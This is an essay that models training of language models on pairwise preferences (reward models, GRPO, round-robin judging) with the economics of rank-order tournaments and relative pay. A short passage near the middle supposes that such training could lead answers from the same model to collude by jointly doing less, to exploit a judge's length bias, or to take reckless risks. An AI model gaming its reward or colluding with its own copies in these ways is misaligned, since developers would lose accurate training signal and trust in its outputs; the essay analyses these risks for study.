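# Rank-order tournaments and relative performance evaluation as models of training on pairwise preferences

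## What does it mean to reward a comparison instead of a score?

A rank-order tournament pays people fixed prizes for finishing first, second and so on, whatever the margin. It is one case of relative performance evaluation, the broader practice of basing a person's reward on how their output compares with that of their peers. Sales contests work this way, and promotions often do. Economists have modelled such schemes since about 1980, largely to find out when an employer does better by comparing workers than by paying each for their own output.

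Developers of large language models face a similar choice. Many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation, have no answer key. For these tasks, developers commonly have the model write several answers to the same request, ask a person or another model which is better, and train the model to make answers like the better one more likely. This training rewards a comparison, and economists have worked out in some detail how people behave under such rewards. Their results may suggest what the training could do to a model.

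### An employer who cannot see effort

The economic theory starts from a hidden action, a choice that the person being rewarded makes and the rewarder can only infer from results. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, noted that this is common in insurance, employment and the delegation of decisions. His later Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, contains the simplest version of the model. A worker chooses an effort level e, which is costly to the worker. The employer sees only the output x = e + ε, where ε is everything outside the worker's control, including measurement error. Before the work begins, the employer announces a pay rule that can depend on x but not on e. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that an employer can infer from an outcome that one action is more likely than another, but cannot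 be certain which one the worker took.

Suppose an employer has two workers, Ada and Ben, and this week Ada produced 12 units and Ben produced 10. Ada may have worked harder. Or both may have put in enough effort to produce 9 units, in a good week that added 2 units to everyone's output, and luck may have added 1 unit to Ada's output and taken 1 from Ben's. The employer sees only the output, so he can't tell which happened.

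The good week is a common shock, a random influence that affects every contestant's measured output alike. The lucky and unlucky units are individual noise, which affects only one contestant's measured output. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the example of salesmen with similar territories in one region. Regional business conditions raise or lower all their sales together, and the national office cannot observe those conditions directly.

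Holmström shows that if the worker is indifferent to risk, the employer loses nothing by being unable to observe effort. The worker can pay the employer a fixed charge and keep the whole value of the output, and will then choose the right effort out of self-interest. But most people are risk averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Pay that follows output depends partly on luck, so the employer has to compensate them for bearing that risk. Stronger incentives therefore cost more, and the employer must weigh their benefit against that cost.

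### Three ways to pay for 12 and 10

A piece rate pays workers in proportion to their own measured output, here $5 a unit. A second scheme pays each worker $55, plus $5 for every unit above the pair's average or minus $5 for every unit below it. A third scheme, a tournament, pays $60 for the higher output and $50 for the lower, so the prize spread, the difference between winning and losing, is $10. The table gives Ada's pay first and Ben's second.

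| Outputs of Ada and Ben | Piece rate | Pay relative to the pair's average | Two-prize tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | $60, $50 | $60, $50 | $60, $50 |
| 17 and 15 | $85, $75 | $60, $50 | $60, $50 |
| 20 and 10 | $100, $50 | $80, $30 | $60, $50 |

In the first row, all three schemes pay the same. The second row adds 5 units to both outputs, as a common shock would. Only the piece rate changes what the workers earn. The other two schemes ignore the overall level of output, so they reward neither the good luck the workers shared nor any extra effort they both made. In the third row, Ada pulls far ahead. Pay relative to the average still reflects the size of her lead, while tournament pay depends only on who produced more.

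The schemes also differ in how much one more unit from Ada changes pay. Under the piece rate, it earns her $5 and doesn't affect Ben's pay. Under pay relative to the average, it earns her only $2.50, because it also raises the average she must beat, and it takes $2.50 from Ben. In the tournament, it earns her $10 if it changes the order and nothing otherwise. She works for the chance that it will, so effort in a tournament depends on the prize spread. Under both comparative schemes, the employer pays out $110 in every row, so nobody can tell from the wage bill how much the two workers produced.

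Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, the paper that began the economic study of tournaments, explained why an employer might reward workers by rank even though a ranking discards information about how much each person produced. A tournament has the advantage when finding out who did better costs less than measuring each person's output. When output is easy to count, a piece rate avoids the need to compare workers. They noted that salesmen typically work for piece rates, while corporate executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills do not. Lazear and Rosen interpreted the president's salary as a prize meant to make everyone below him work for it.

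Comparing workers also removes errors that affect both of them equally. If the same supervisor marks both too generously, both marks rise but the ranking does not change. This benefits risk-averse workers because their pay no longer depends on the supervisor's generosity.

### How a language model learns from comparisons

Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers and draws one. This probability distribution is called the policy, and the term is also used for the model being trained. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate answers that people have written. They train it on preferences after that because qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to specify through a single correct answer.

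Comparisons are also easier to get than good examples. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they could not yet have written it themselves. Some developers collect finer judgments. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces each comparison to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. This discards the strength of the preference, just as a tournament with two fixed prizes ignores the winner's margin.

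In each round of training, the policy produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a judge, either a person or a model, compares them. Liu and colleagues reproduce one record in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the user preferred the second answer. Developers then convert these judgments into rewards and update the policy to make highly rewarded answers more probable. They can do the conversion in two ways.

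**A reward model.** Developers can use the recorded verdicts to fit a reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score. The standard assumption behind the fit is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

- Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, so the judge prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.
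- Scores of 102 and 101 also differ by 1, so the probability is again about 0.73.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. As the example shows, and as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can determine only differences between scores. The level is lost, as it was when Ada and Ben's outputs rose from 12 and 10 to 17 and 15. But many verdicts together can partly recover the margin, which is missing from any single verdict. If judges prefer A in 95 cases out of 100, the fitted gap is about 2.9, compared with 1 for the answer that wins 73 times. Treating this gap as the margin means accepting a measure of how consistently judges prefer an answer, which need not be how much better the answer is.

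Once the reward model exists, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, because otherwise the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization adjusts the policy from the recorded pairs without fitting a separate reward model.

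Developers can instead skip the fitted score and reward each answer directly for its results against others. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a round robin. The judge compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Four answers in a clear order receive 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 whether all are excellent or all are poor, so the rewards work like a fixed list of prizes for rank. The judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, to offset any bias toward the answer shown first or second. Eight answers make 28 pairs and therefore 56 judgments, so Zhang and colleagues train with a knockout format, in which the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

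NVIDIA also uses comparisons among a model's own answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has a judge model compare all pairs of answers to each prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how such a judge is trained. The judge first reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. The resulting reward can therefore retain some of the margin between answers, which puts it between a pure tournament and a score.

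### Subtracting the group's average

Comparison can enter again at the last step, even when a reward model has scored each answer separately. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the update depends on each answer's group-relative advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it as the answer's reward minus the mean reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation:

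advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

- Rewards of 12 and 10 have mean 11 and standard deviation 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1.
- Rewards of 20 and 10 have mean 15 and standard deviation 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

*OR Else* (2026) interprets a positive advantage as meaning that an answer scored above its group's mean. The update makes that answer more probable and makes answers below the mean less probable. Subtracting the mean rewards an answer relative to its group, much as a worker might be paid relative to the average of their peers. In a group of two, also dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the margin between the scores and leaves two fixed prizes. In larger groups, the margin still has some effect. With rewards of 12, 10, 10 and 8, the best answer has an advantage of about 1.4, and raising its reward to 20 increases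 the advantage to about 1.7.

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) call group-relative methods the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. They show that answers in a group compete with each other once each answer's reward depends on the other answers.

The division also helps to explain why some developers prefer verdicts to scores. Zhang and colleagues found that as a policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time gives them scores in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When they had the judge score the same answers repeatedly, its scores for a single answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation then magnifies the judge's inconsistency into a full-sized training signal. Their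 remedy relies on the same premise as Lazear and Rosen's case for tournaments, that an observer can often order two things more reliably than measure either.

When training rewards comparisons, the average reward may not show whether the answers are improving. In a round robin without ties, it stays at one half however good the answers become, just as the wage bill stayed at $110. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which also ranks answers within groups, therefore does not use the reward curve to judge whether training has converged, and tests the model on separate tasks instead.

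### Four questions for training

The analogy between workers and answers is imperfect, most obviously because a single policy usually writes all the competing answers. Still, the theory suggests four things to look for in a model trained on comparisons.

A supervisor's generosity doesn't affect a ranking of two workers because it applies to both equally. A judge model's bias, such as a preference for longer answers, cancels out only if the answers being compared share the feature that triggers it.

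Pay relative to the average gives contestants a reason to harm each other. Ada gains $2.50 when she makes one more unit, and the same $2.50 when Ben makes one fewer. Economists call it sabotage when a contestant spends effort or resources to lower a rival's measured performance. Holmström cautions that comparing people who work together can damage their cooperation.

If Ada and Ben both agreed to do half as much work, the tournament would still pay $60 and $50. Lazear and Rosen ruled this out by assuming that contestants neither communicate nor collude. That assumption may not hold when the answers being compared come from the same set of model weights.

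Rewarding only the order of two answers may encourage risk-taking, because a daring answer that fails badly receives no less reward than one that loses narrowly. A language model can choose between a cautious answer and a daring one, whereas Lazear and Rosen's workers choose how much they produce on average but not how much the result varies with luck.

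## How does a tournament create effort, and when does it match pay for output?

Ada's effort in a tournament depends on the prize spread and on how much one more unit of effort improves her chance of winning. Lazear and Rosen modeled both and found that if workers don't mind risk, a well-designed tournament produces the same effort as a piece rate.

### From the prize spread to effort

In the model, a worker's measured output is

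q = μ + ε

Here μ is the average output the worker aims for, and ε is luck, which averages zero. Aiming for μ costs the worker C(μ), and each additional unit costs more than the one before. Lazear and Rosen modeled careers, with μ as skill built up early and q as lifetime output, but the same mathematics applies to a week's effort. Ada and Ben face the same costs, and their luck is independent. The worker with the higher output earns W1, and the other earns W2.

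Ada wins if her lead in effort is larger than Ben's lead in luck:

μ_Ada − μ_Ben > ε_Ben − ε_Ada

Let G(x) be the probability that the difference in luck on the right is less than x, and let g(x) be its density, which measures how likely the difference is to fall close to x. Ada then wins with probability G(μ_Ada − μ_Ben), and her expected payoff is

W2 + (W1 − W2) × G(μ_Ada − μ_Ben) − C(μ_Ada)

She receives the loser's prize in any case, and the spread on top of it if she wins. A little more effort raises her chance of winning at the rate g(μ_Ada − μ_Ben). She adds effort until the gain from the next unit only just covers its cost, C′(μ_Ada):

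(W1 − W2) × g(μ_Ada − μ_Ben) = C′(μ_Ada)

Ben's condition is the same with the names exchanged. Because their luck has the same distribution, a lead of a given size in luck is as likely for Ada as for Ben, so g has the same value in both conditions. Their marginal costs must then be equal, and so must their efforts. With no gap in effort, the condition becomes

C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

The density g(0) measures how often luck leaves the two workers almost level, which is when a little more effort decides the result. Each worker wins half the time, and luck alone determines who wins, but a worker who slacked would have a lower chance of winning. Adding the same amount to both prizes makes people more willing to enter but does not change their effort.

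### Why competing employers arrive at the piece-rate effort

Suppose each unit of output sells for V. Under a piece rate, competition between employers pushes the rate up to V, so a worker who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which the marginal cost of effort, C′(μ), equals V. This level is efficient because the last unit of effort costs as much as the output it adds is worth.

Employers who run tournaments also compete for workers, so their prizes must add up to what the two workers are expected to produce, or W1 + W2 = 2Vμ. On average each worker receives Vμ and bears the cost C(μ). The employer who attracts workers is the one whose spread makes Vμ − C(μ) as large as possible, and this again requires C′(μ) = V. Combining the two conditions gives the prizes:

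W1 = Vμ + V / (2g(0))

W2 = Vμ − V / (2g(0))

For example, suppose V = 1, C(μ) = μ²/2, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

- The marginal cost of effort is μ, so the efficient effort is 1. It produces 1 and costs 0.5, which leaves each worker 0.5 on average.
- The difference between two independent draws of luck has a variance of 2, so g(0) = 1/(2√π), or about 0.282.
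- The spread must be 1/0.282, or about 3.54.
- The prizes are therefore about 2.77 and −0.77.

Lazear and Rosen interpret this as a bet. Each worker receives the expected value of their product, 1, and puts up a stake of 1.77. The winner takes both stakes, so the loser has to pay 0.77 overall. Workers exert effort to win the other person's stake, whereas in other economic models a worker posts a bond and gets it back for satisfactory work.

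The stake matters in practice because many employers can't charge a worker for losing. If the loser's prize in this example is zero, each unit of prize money adds 0.28 units of effort from each worker, or 0.56 in total, so the output is always worth less than the prize. Without payments from losers, the employer can cover the prize only if the standard deviation of luck is below about 0.56.

A larger spread would produce more effort but leave the workers worse off. With a spread of 5, each would aim for 1.41, but the extra output would be worth less than the extra effort it took, leaving each worker with about 0.42 on average instead of 0.50. A competing employer could attract both of them with a smaller spread. A spread of 2, however, would leave each with only about 0.41, because they would work too little.

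Average pay equals average product in this model, but a worker's actual pay almost never equals what that worker produced. Ada and Ben put in the same effort, yet one is paid 3.54 more than the other.

The result also holds for larger contests. In the working-paper version, Lazear and Rosen showed that with three equal contestants, a little more effort raises the chance of coming first as much as it lowers the chance of coming last. The chance of coming second stays the same, so the second prize has no effect on effort. In the example, the gap between first and last prize must still be 3.54, and the second prize can be any amount as long as the three prizes add up to 3.

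### How luck changes the prizes, and why a tournament needs some

When luck matters more, fewer results are close enough for extra effort to change. Each unit of effort then adds less to the chance of winning, so the employer must widen the prize spread to keep effort the same. If luck is normally distributed, the spread in the example is 3.54 times the standard deviation of each worker's luck.

The table shows the prizes that should lead both workers to aim for 1. Its last column gives Ada's expected payoff if she makes no effort while Ben still aims for 1. If she also aims for 1, her expected payoff is always 0.50.

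| Standard deviation of luck | Prize spread | Winner's prize | Loser's prize | Ada's payoff from no effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.09 | 4.54 | −2.54 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 2.77 | −0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the last two rows, Ada does better by making no effort, because the prizes are so close together that the loser's prize alone is worth more than the 0.50 she would get by working. Her best alternative to working as intended is usually a small effort rather than none, and when she can choose it, the tournament stops producing the intended effort at a standard deviation of about 0.29.

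The workers can't both settle on doing nothing either. With a standard deviation of 0.25, if Ben stops working, Ada's best reply is to aim for about 0.45, which wins nine times out of ten. Ben would then want to respond. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither worker gains by changing. The condition for effort allows only one candidate, in which both aim for 1, but Ada gains by abandoning it. No fixed level of effort is therefore an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen concluded that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

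An employer can restore the equilibrium by offering a smaller prize spread, but workers then exert less effort. When luck has a standard deviation of 0.25, the highest effort a tournament can sustain is about 0.87. A piece rate doesn't have this problem, because a worker paid for each unit cannot collect a good wage for doing nothing. It produces the efficient effort of 1 even when luck doesn't affect output.

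### When workers dislike risk

The equivalence fails for risk-averse workers, because a tournament makes their pay more uncertain than a piece rate that gives the same incentive.

Suppose the employer wants Ada to gain r for each further unit of effort. A piece rate of r gives her pay a standard deviation of rσ, where σ is the standard deviation of luck. To create the same incentive, a tournament must set the two prizes 1.77rσ above and below their average, which makes the variance of her pay π (about 3.14) times as large. Ben's luck accounts for a factor of 2, since it now affects her pay as much as her own does. The remaining factor of π/2 arises because her pay depends only on whether she wins, not on the margin.

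Because risk is costly, employers weaken the incentive under both schemes, and they weaken it more in a tournament. For the example with V = 1 and C(μ) = μ²/2, Lazear and Rosen's approximations are

effort under a piece rate ≈ 1 / (1 + sσ²)

effort in a tournament ≈ 1 / (1 + πsσ²)

where s measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk. They found that if s does not depend on the worker's income, the piece rate is always better for the worker, at least with normal luck and this form of cost.

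They then tried a case in which people mind a given gamble less as they become richer, using a utility proportional to the square root of income. Workers had other income of either 100 or 25, compared with an average product of about 1. The figures they published include these:

| Other income | Variance of luck | Effort, piece rate | Effort, tournament | Expected utility, piece rate | Expected utility, tournament |
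|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.9984 | 5.012155 | 5.012465 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9950 | 0.9846 | 5.012100 | 5.012295 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.9436 | 0.8420 | 5.011420 | 5.010515 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.9980 | 0.9938 | 2.524665 | 2.524725 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.9807 | 0.9419 | 2.524237 | 2.523437 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.8094 | 0.5741 | 2.519930 | 2.514282 |

On these figures, the richer worker prefers the tournament when the variance of luck is below about 3, and the poorer worker only when it is below about 0.2. Lazear and Rosen attributed this pattern to prizes cutting off the extremes of income that a piece rate allows, and suggested that richer workers would choose tournaments and poorer ones piece rates.

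But the tournament's narrow lead at low variance looks like a computing error. In the first row, both schemes give the worker an average income of 100.50 after costs. By Lazear and Rosen's formulas, the variance of that income is about 0.10 under the piece rate and 0.31 in the tournament, so a risk-averse worker should prefer the piece rate. Recalculated from their utility function, the piece rate's expected utility is 5.012478, slightly above the tournament's 5.012465. The published piece-rate utilities are all 0.006% to 0.007% too low, which is roughly the error that would come from leaving out luck more than four standard deviations from the average. Correcting these utilities puts the piece rate ahead in every row.

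In their 1979 working paper, Lazear and Rosen reported that tournaments were better than piece rates for risk-averse workers when luck mattered a great deal. They included a case for which they later found the piece rate always better. When each worker's luck is independent, their model provides no sound example of a risk-averse worker who gains from a tournament. The comparison can change if a common shock moves both workers' outputs, because ranking the workers removes the shock's effect.

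### What a cheaper measurement is worth

An employer may still choose a tournament because it requires less measurement, an argument Lazear and Rosen based on the theory of measurement. Knowing how much two people produced is enough to rank them, but their ranking doesn't show how much each produced.

Lazear and Rosen's main case was the chief executive, whose output is the effect on the whole firm's profits. Giving every candidate the job to measure this would cost a firm too much, so it watches them in lower posts and judges who did best. Lazear and Rosen regarded these assessments as inherently rankings, even though profit itself is measured in exact amounts.

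If workers are indifferent to risk, the two schemes are otherwise equal, so any saving on measurement decides between them. If workers are risk averse, the saving must cover the cost of the extra risk. When the utilities are converted into money, with the correction to the piece rate, the tournament is worse by about 0.005, or 0.5% of what the worker produces, for the worker with other income of 100 and a variance of 1. For the worker with other income of 25 and a variance of 12, it is worse by about 0.12, so only a large saving would justify it.

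An employer can also avoid measuring exact output by paying the higher prize to anyone who passes a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen showed that the right spread between the prizes again gives efficient effort. In the example, with a standard of 1, that spread falls from 3.54 to 2.51 because the opponent's luck no longer matters. But the employer has to know how much output is satisfactory, and for a complex job this may be impossible to judge without looking at what other people achieved.

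### Do people behave as the model predicts?

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) ran the first laboratory test of the theory in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*. Each participant chose a number instead of doing real work, and higher numbers cost more money but improved the chance of winning a prize. The experimenters therefore knew the exact cost of effort, which they could not have known for a real task.

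*Learning by not doing* (Merlo and Schotter, 2003) uses a similar task. A player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the computer adds a random number between −40 and 40, with every value equally likely. The player with the higher total receives 29 units of laboratory money, and the other receives 17.2. Each player then pays the square of their chosen number, divided by 500.

The condition C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0) predicts the effort μ that players should choose. The prize spread W1 − W2 is 11.8, the density of a tie in luck g(0) is 1/80, and the marginal cost C′(μ) is 2μ/500. Solving for μ gives 36.9, so the best whole number is 37.

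Bull and colleagues ran ten experiments with 225 economics students at New York University. In *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, their slides on the study, Preuß, Schweda and Worch report that nine experiments lasted 12 rounds and one lasted 25. The instructions used neutral words, and the analysis used choices from the last round. When contestants had equal costs, their average effort did not differ significantly from the theory's prediction. It was also similar to average effort under a piece rate, as the theory requires.

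Individual choices fitted the theory much less well. In equilibrium, equal contestants should all choose the same number, but they did not. The variance of effort under the piece rate was less than a third of the variance in any of the nine tournaments. Giving contestants more information did not significantly reduce the variation.

One possible reason is that a tournament is harder to think through than a piece rate, because a contestant has to guess what the opponent will do. Preuß and colleagues report that the opponent's suspected deviations from the predicted effort affected the variance. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because choices still varied widely when Merlo and Schotter replaced the opponent with a computer that always chose 37 and told the players so. Thirty-one people played 75 rounds for small sums and then one surprise round at 75 times the stakes. In that last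 round, their choices averaged 51 and ranged from 1 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 26. Only one person chose exactly 37, and nine chose 65 or more, for which the expected payoff is lower than for choosing 0.

This result also weakens the support that Bull and colleagues' averages give the model. An average can match the prediction because high and low mistakes cancel out, but in Merlo and Schotter's experiment the mistakes did not cancel out. Another 31 people, who had only watched someone else play, did better. Their choices averaged 41, and half chose 37 or less.

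Drago and Heywood (1989), in *Tournaments, Piece Rates, and the Shape of the Payoff Function*, offered a simpler explanation for some of the variation: mistakes cost little. In Merlo and Schotter's task, a player who chose 51 instead of 37 in the surprise round could expect about $14.84 instead of $15.27. After 75 rounds in which luck moved the total by up to 40 either way, a player might easily miss so small a difference.

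Song and Houser (2023), in *Asymmetric shocks in contests*, later tested how prizes should depend on the distribution of luck. People competed in groups of three that changed every round. In one version, every value of luck within a range was equally likely. In the other, very bad luck was more common than very good luck. For contests that rewarded only first place, the theory called for a prize spread of 10,000 tokens in the first version and 5,775 in the second, and predicted an effort of 80 in both. With these spreads, average effort did not differ significantly between the versions.

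Song and Houser also examined what happens when opponents work harder than they should. With the lopsided form of luck and a prize only for first place, a contestant's best response to such opponents is to give up and take the lower prize, for the same reason that Ada gives up when luck matters too little. But people kept competing. A tournament may therefore still produce effort in some cases where the theory predicts that contestants will drop out, although they lose money by staying in.

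Their review of earlier experiments describes the same general pattern that Bull and colleagues found, with average effort in rank-order tournaments close to the prediction but wide differences between individuals. The design of the contest can reduce those differences. In a 2009 experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, which Song and Houser discuss, effort varied much less when people could choose between a tournament and a piece rate. *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (2015) compared prizes for first place, penalties for last place, and both together. The penalty for last place produced the least variation, and the combination produced the most effort, especially in larger groups.

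Evidence from real contests is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe the cost of effort. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, followed professional auto racing drivers and found that the prize spread affected their performance. Given the size of the spread, the distribution of prizes had little influence, as Lazear and Rosen's model broadly predicts for contestants who are indifferent to risk. The spread also affected the drivers' safety, which the model does not cover.

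## When does comparison with a peer remove noise, and when does it add noise?

Comparing Ada with Ben removes any common shock from her pay but adds Ben's luck. Her pay becomes steadier only if the first effect is larger than the second.

### The common shock against Ben's luck

Ada's output is now

q_Ada = e_Ada + θ + ε_Ada

where e_Ada is her effort, θ is the common shock, with variance c, and ε_Ada is her individual noise, with variance v. Ben's output has the same form, with the same θ but his own effort and noise. The shock and the two workers' noise are independent of each other.

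Suppose the employer wants each further unit of effort to earn Ada $1. Under a piece rate of $1 a unit, her pay varies with θ + ε_Ada, so its variance is c + v. The employer could instead pay her $1 for every unit by which she beats Ben, on top of a fixed wage. Her pay then varies with

q_Ada − q_Ben = e_Ada − e_Ben + ε_Ada − ε_Ben

Suppose each worker's output includes individual noise with variance v and a common shock with variance c, all independent. If pay rises one for one with a worker's own output, its variance is v + c. If it rises one for one with the difference between two workers' outputs, the common shock cancels and the variance is 2v, as *Prizes and incentives* (Nalebuff and Stiglitz, 1983) also shows. Comparison therefore makes pay steadier only if c is greater than v.

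- With c = 4 and v = 1, the variance is 5 under the piece rate and 2 under the comparison.
- With c = 0 and v = 1, it is 1 under the piece rate and 2 under the comparison, which has only added Ben's luck.

A two-prize tournament needs a larger common shock to reduce noise. With normally distributed luck, the variance of tournament pay is πv for the same incentive, so it is lower than the variance of piece-rate pay only when c is more than about 2.14 times v.

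That multiple depends on how individual luck is distributed. If luck is nearly always very good or very bad, two equal workers finish almost level about half the time, so a small prize spread creates a strong incentive. Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that a contest can then beat a piece rate even without a common shock. The contest wins because a piece rate has to be linear in output, and a nonlinear individual contract would beat both.

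### How much of Ben's output to subtract

The employer doesn't have to subtract all of Ben's output. He can base Ada's pay on q_Ada − w × q_Ben, with a weight w between 0 and 1. Her own effort earns her $1 a unit whatever the weight, and the variance of her pay is

(1 − w)²c + v + w²v

The three terms come from the remaining common shock, Ada's luck and Ben's luck. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

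w = c / (c + v)

With c = 4 and v = 1, the best weight is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.16 + 1 + 0.64 = 1.8. Raising the weight to 1 would remove the remaining 0.16 of common noise but increase the noise from Ben's luck by 0.36.

Ben's output is an imperfect measure of the week's effect on production. If he produces 5 units more than expected, the employer's best guess is that the week contributed 4 and Ben's own luck contributed 1. Subtracting all 5 from Ada's output would also subtract the unit attributed to Ben's luck, which did not affect her output.

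The table shows the variance of Ada's pay when v = 1 and each scheme gives her the same incentive.

| Variance of common shock | Piece rate | All of Ben's output subtracted | Best weight on Ben's output | Variance at best weight | Two-prize tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 3.14 |

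In the third row, subtracting Ben's output already beats the piece rate, but a tournament still does worse than either.

Comparison is less likely to add noise when the group is larger. If the employer compares Ada with the average of nine peers, the variance from the peers' individual luck is only a ninth of what it would be with one peer, because their luck largely cancels out. With c = 4, the best weight rises to 0.97 and the variance falls to 1.11. Subtracting the whole average does almost exactly as well. Full subtraction gives a lower variance than a piece rate whenever c is more than a ninth of v, which is useful to know for any method that subtracts a group's average score. Ada still bears the variance of her own luck, however large the group is.

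### Tournaments against the best individual contract

Green and Stokey compared tournaments with contracts that pay each worker for individual output in any form, including a piece rate or a wage with a bonus above some target. In their model, a risk-neutral employer hires identical risk-averse workers. A common shock adds the same amount to everyone's output. The workers may learn something about the shock before they choose their effort, but the employer sees only the outputs. Green and Stokey proved three results.

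**With no common shock, the best individual contract beats the best tournament.** The proof turns any tournament into a cheaper individual contract. Suppose Ada and Ben compete for prizes of $60 and $50, and each one's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If both make the expected effort and Ada produces 1 unit more than expected, she has an 84% chance of beating Ben. The employer can instead offer her a guaranteed payment for that output, which she values as much as an 84% chance of $60 and a 16% chance of $50. If he does the same for every other output, each output is worth as much to Ada as it was in the tournament, so she makes the same effort. But because she dislikes risk, the guaranteed payment is less than the average prize of $58.41, and the employer keeps the difference.

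**If the common shock varies enough, the best tournament beats the best individual contract.** Adding the same amount to every output leaves the ranking unchanged, so the shock affects neither effort nor prizes in a tournament. Under an individual contract, a more variable shock makes it harder to tell effort from good conditions. Green and Stokey assume a limit to how much any reward can be worth to a worker, so larger bonuses can compensate only up to a point. Beyond that point, an employer using individual contracts can do no better than pay a flat wage and accept that nobody will exert effort. The tournament is then the better choice, provided that it beats the flat wage.

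**With enough workers, a tournament does almost as well as an employer who can observe the shock.** In a group of 1,000, the worker who comes 100th almost certainly had a combination of effort and luck near the 90th percentile of the distribution the employer expects, whether the week was good or bad. The employer can therefore pay each rank what he would have paid for the corresponding output with the shock removed. A ranking this large discards very little information, whereas a ranking of two people discards a great deal.

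Green and Stokey also showed that an employer can design the best tournament without knowing how much the common shock varies, but he must know both c and v to choose the best weight on Ben's output. They considered this an advantage of ranking where conditions keep changing.

Wu and Roe (2003) compared tournaments with fixed performance standards in laboratory experiments. Participants playing workers were generally better off under fixed standards unless common shocks were substantial, which fits the theory. But their effort in tournaments appeared to fall as the common shock became more variable. In Green and Stokey's model, a common shock cannot change effort because it cannot change the ranking. Some participants may not have realized that the shock would affect their opponents equally.

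### Why rivalry alone adds nothing

Holmstrom (1982) concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that competition between workers is useful only as a way to extract information. When the common shock is zero, for example, the best weight on Ben's output is also zero, because making Ada compete with him would add risk without giving the employer any more information about her effort.

This follows from Holmström's informativeness principle, under which an employer should use an extra piece of evidence if and only if it reveals something about the worker's choice that her own output does not. Ben's output can show what kind of week it was, and so how much of Ada's output to attribute to effort, even though it isn't direct evidence of how hard she worked.

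Holmström points out that Ada's output already depends on things she doesn't control. Subtracting part of Ben's output removes some of them, so the resulting measure follows her effort more closely. This is his reply to the accounting principle that people's pay should depend only on things they can control, which appears to forbid using Ben's output to set Ada's pay because she doesn't control what he produces.

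The informativeness principle also implies that the employer should compare Ada's output with the group's average if the shocks are normally distributed. The average then contains everything the other workers' results can reveal about the common shock, so the employer gains nothing from also knowing how the workers ranked.

Holmstrom's conclusion assumes that workers care about money and effort but not about winning. In their survey of this literature, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) point out that comparison strengthens incentives for people who seek status. Rivalry can make such people work harder even when the comparison provides no information.

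### When a task turns out to be easy

So far the common shock has added the same amount to output however hard anyone worked. Nalebuff and Stiglitz studied a shock that makes effort itself more productive:

output = θ × effort + individual noise

Here θ measures how easy the task is. Workers find out θ before they choose their effort, but the employer never does. In a tournament, one more unit of effort raises a worker's output by θ, so it adds θ × g(0) to the chance of winning. If workers are indifferent to risk, effort μ costs μ²/2 and the employer has set the prize spread at 1/g(0), each worker chooses effort θ.

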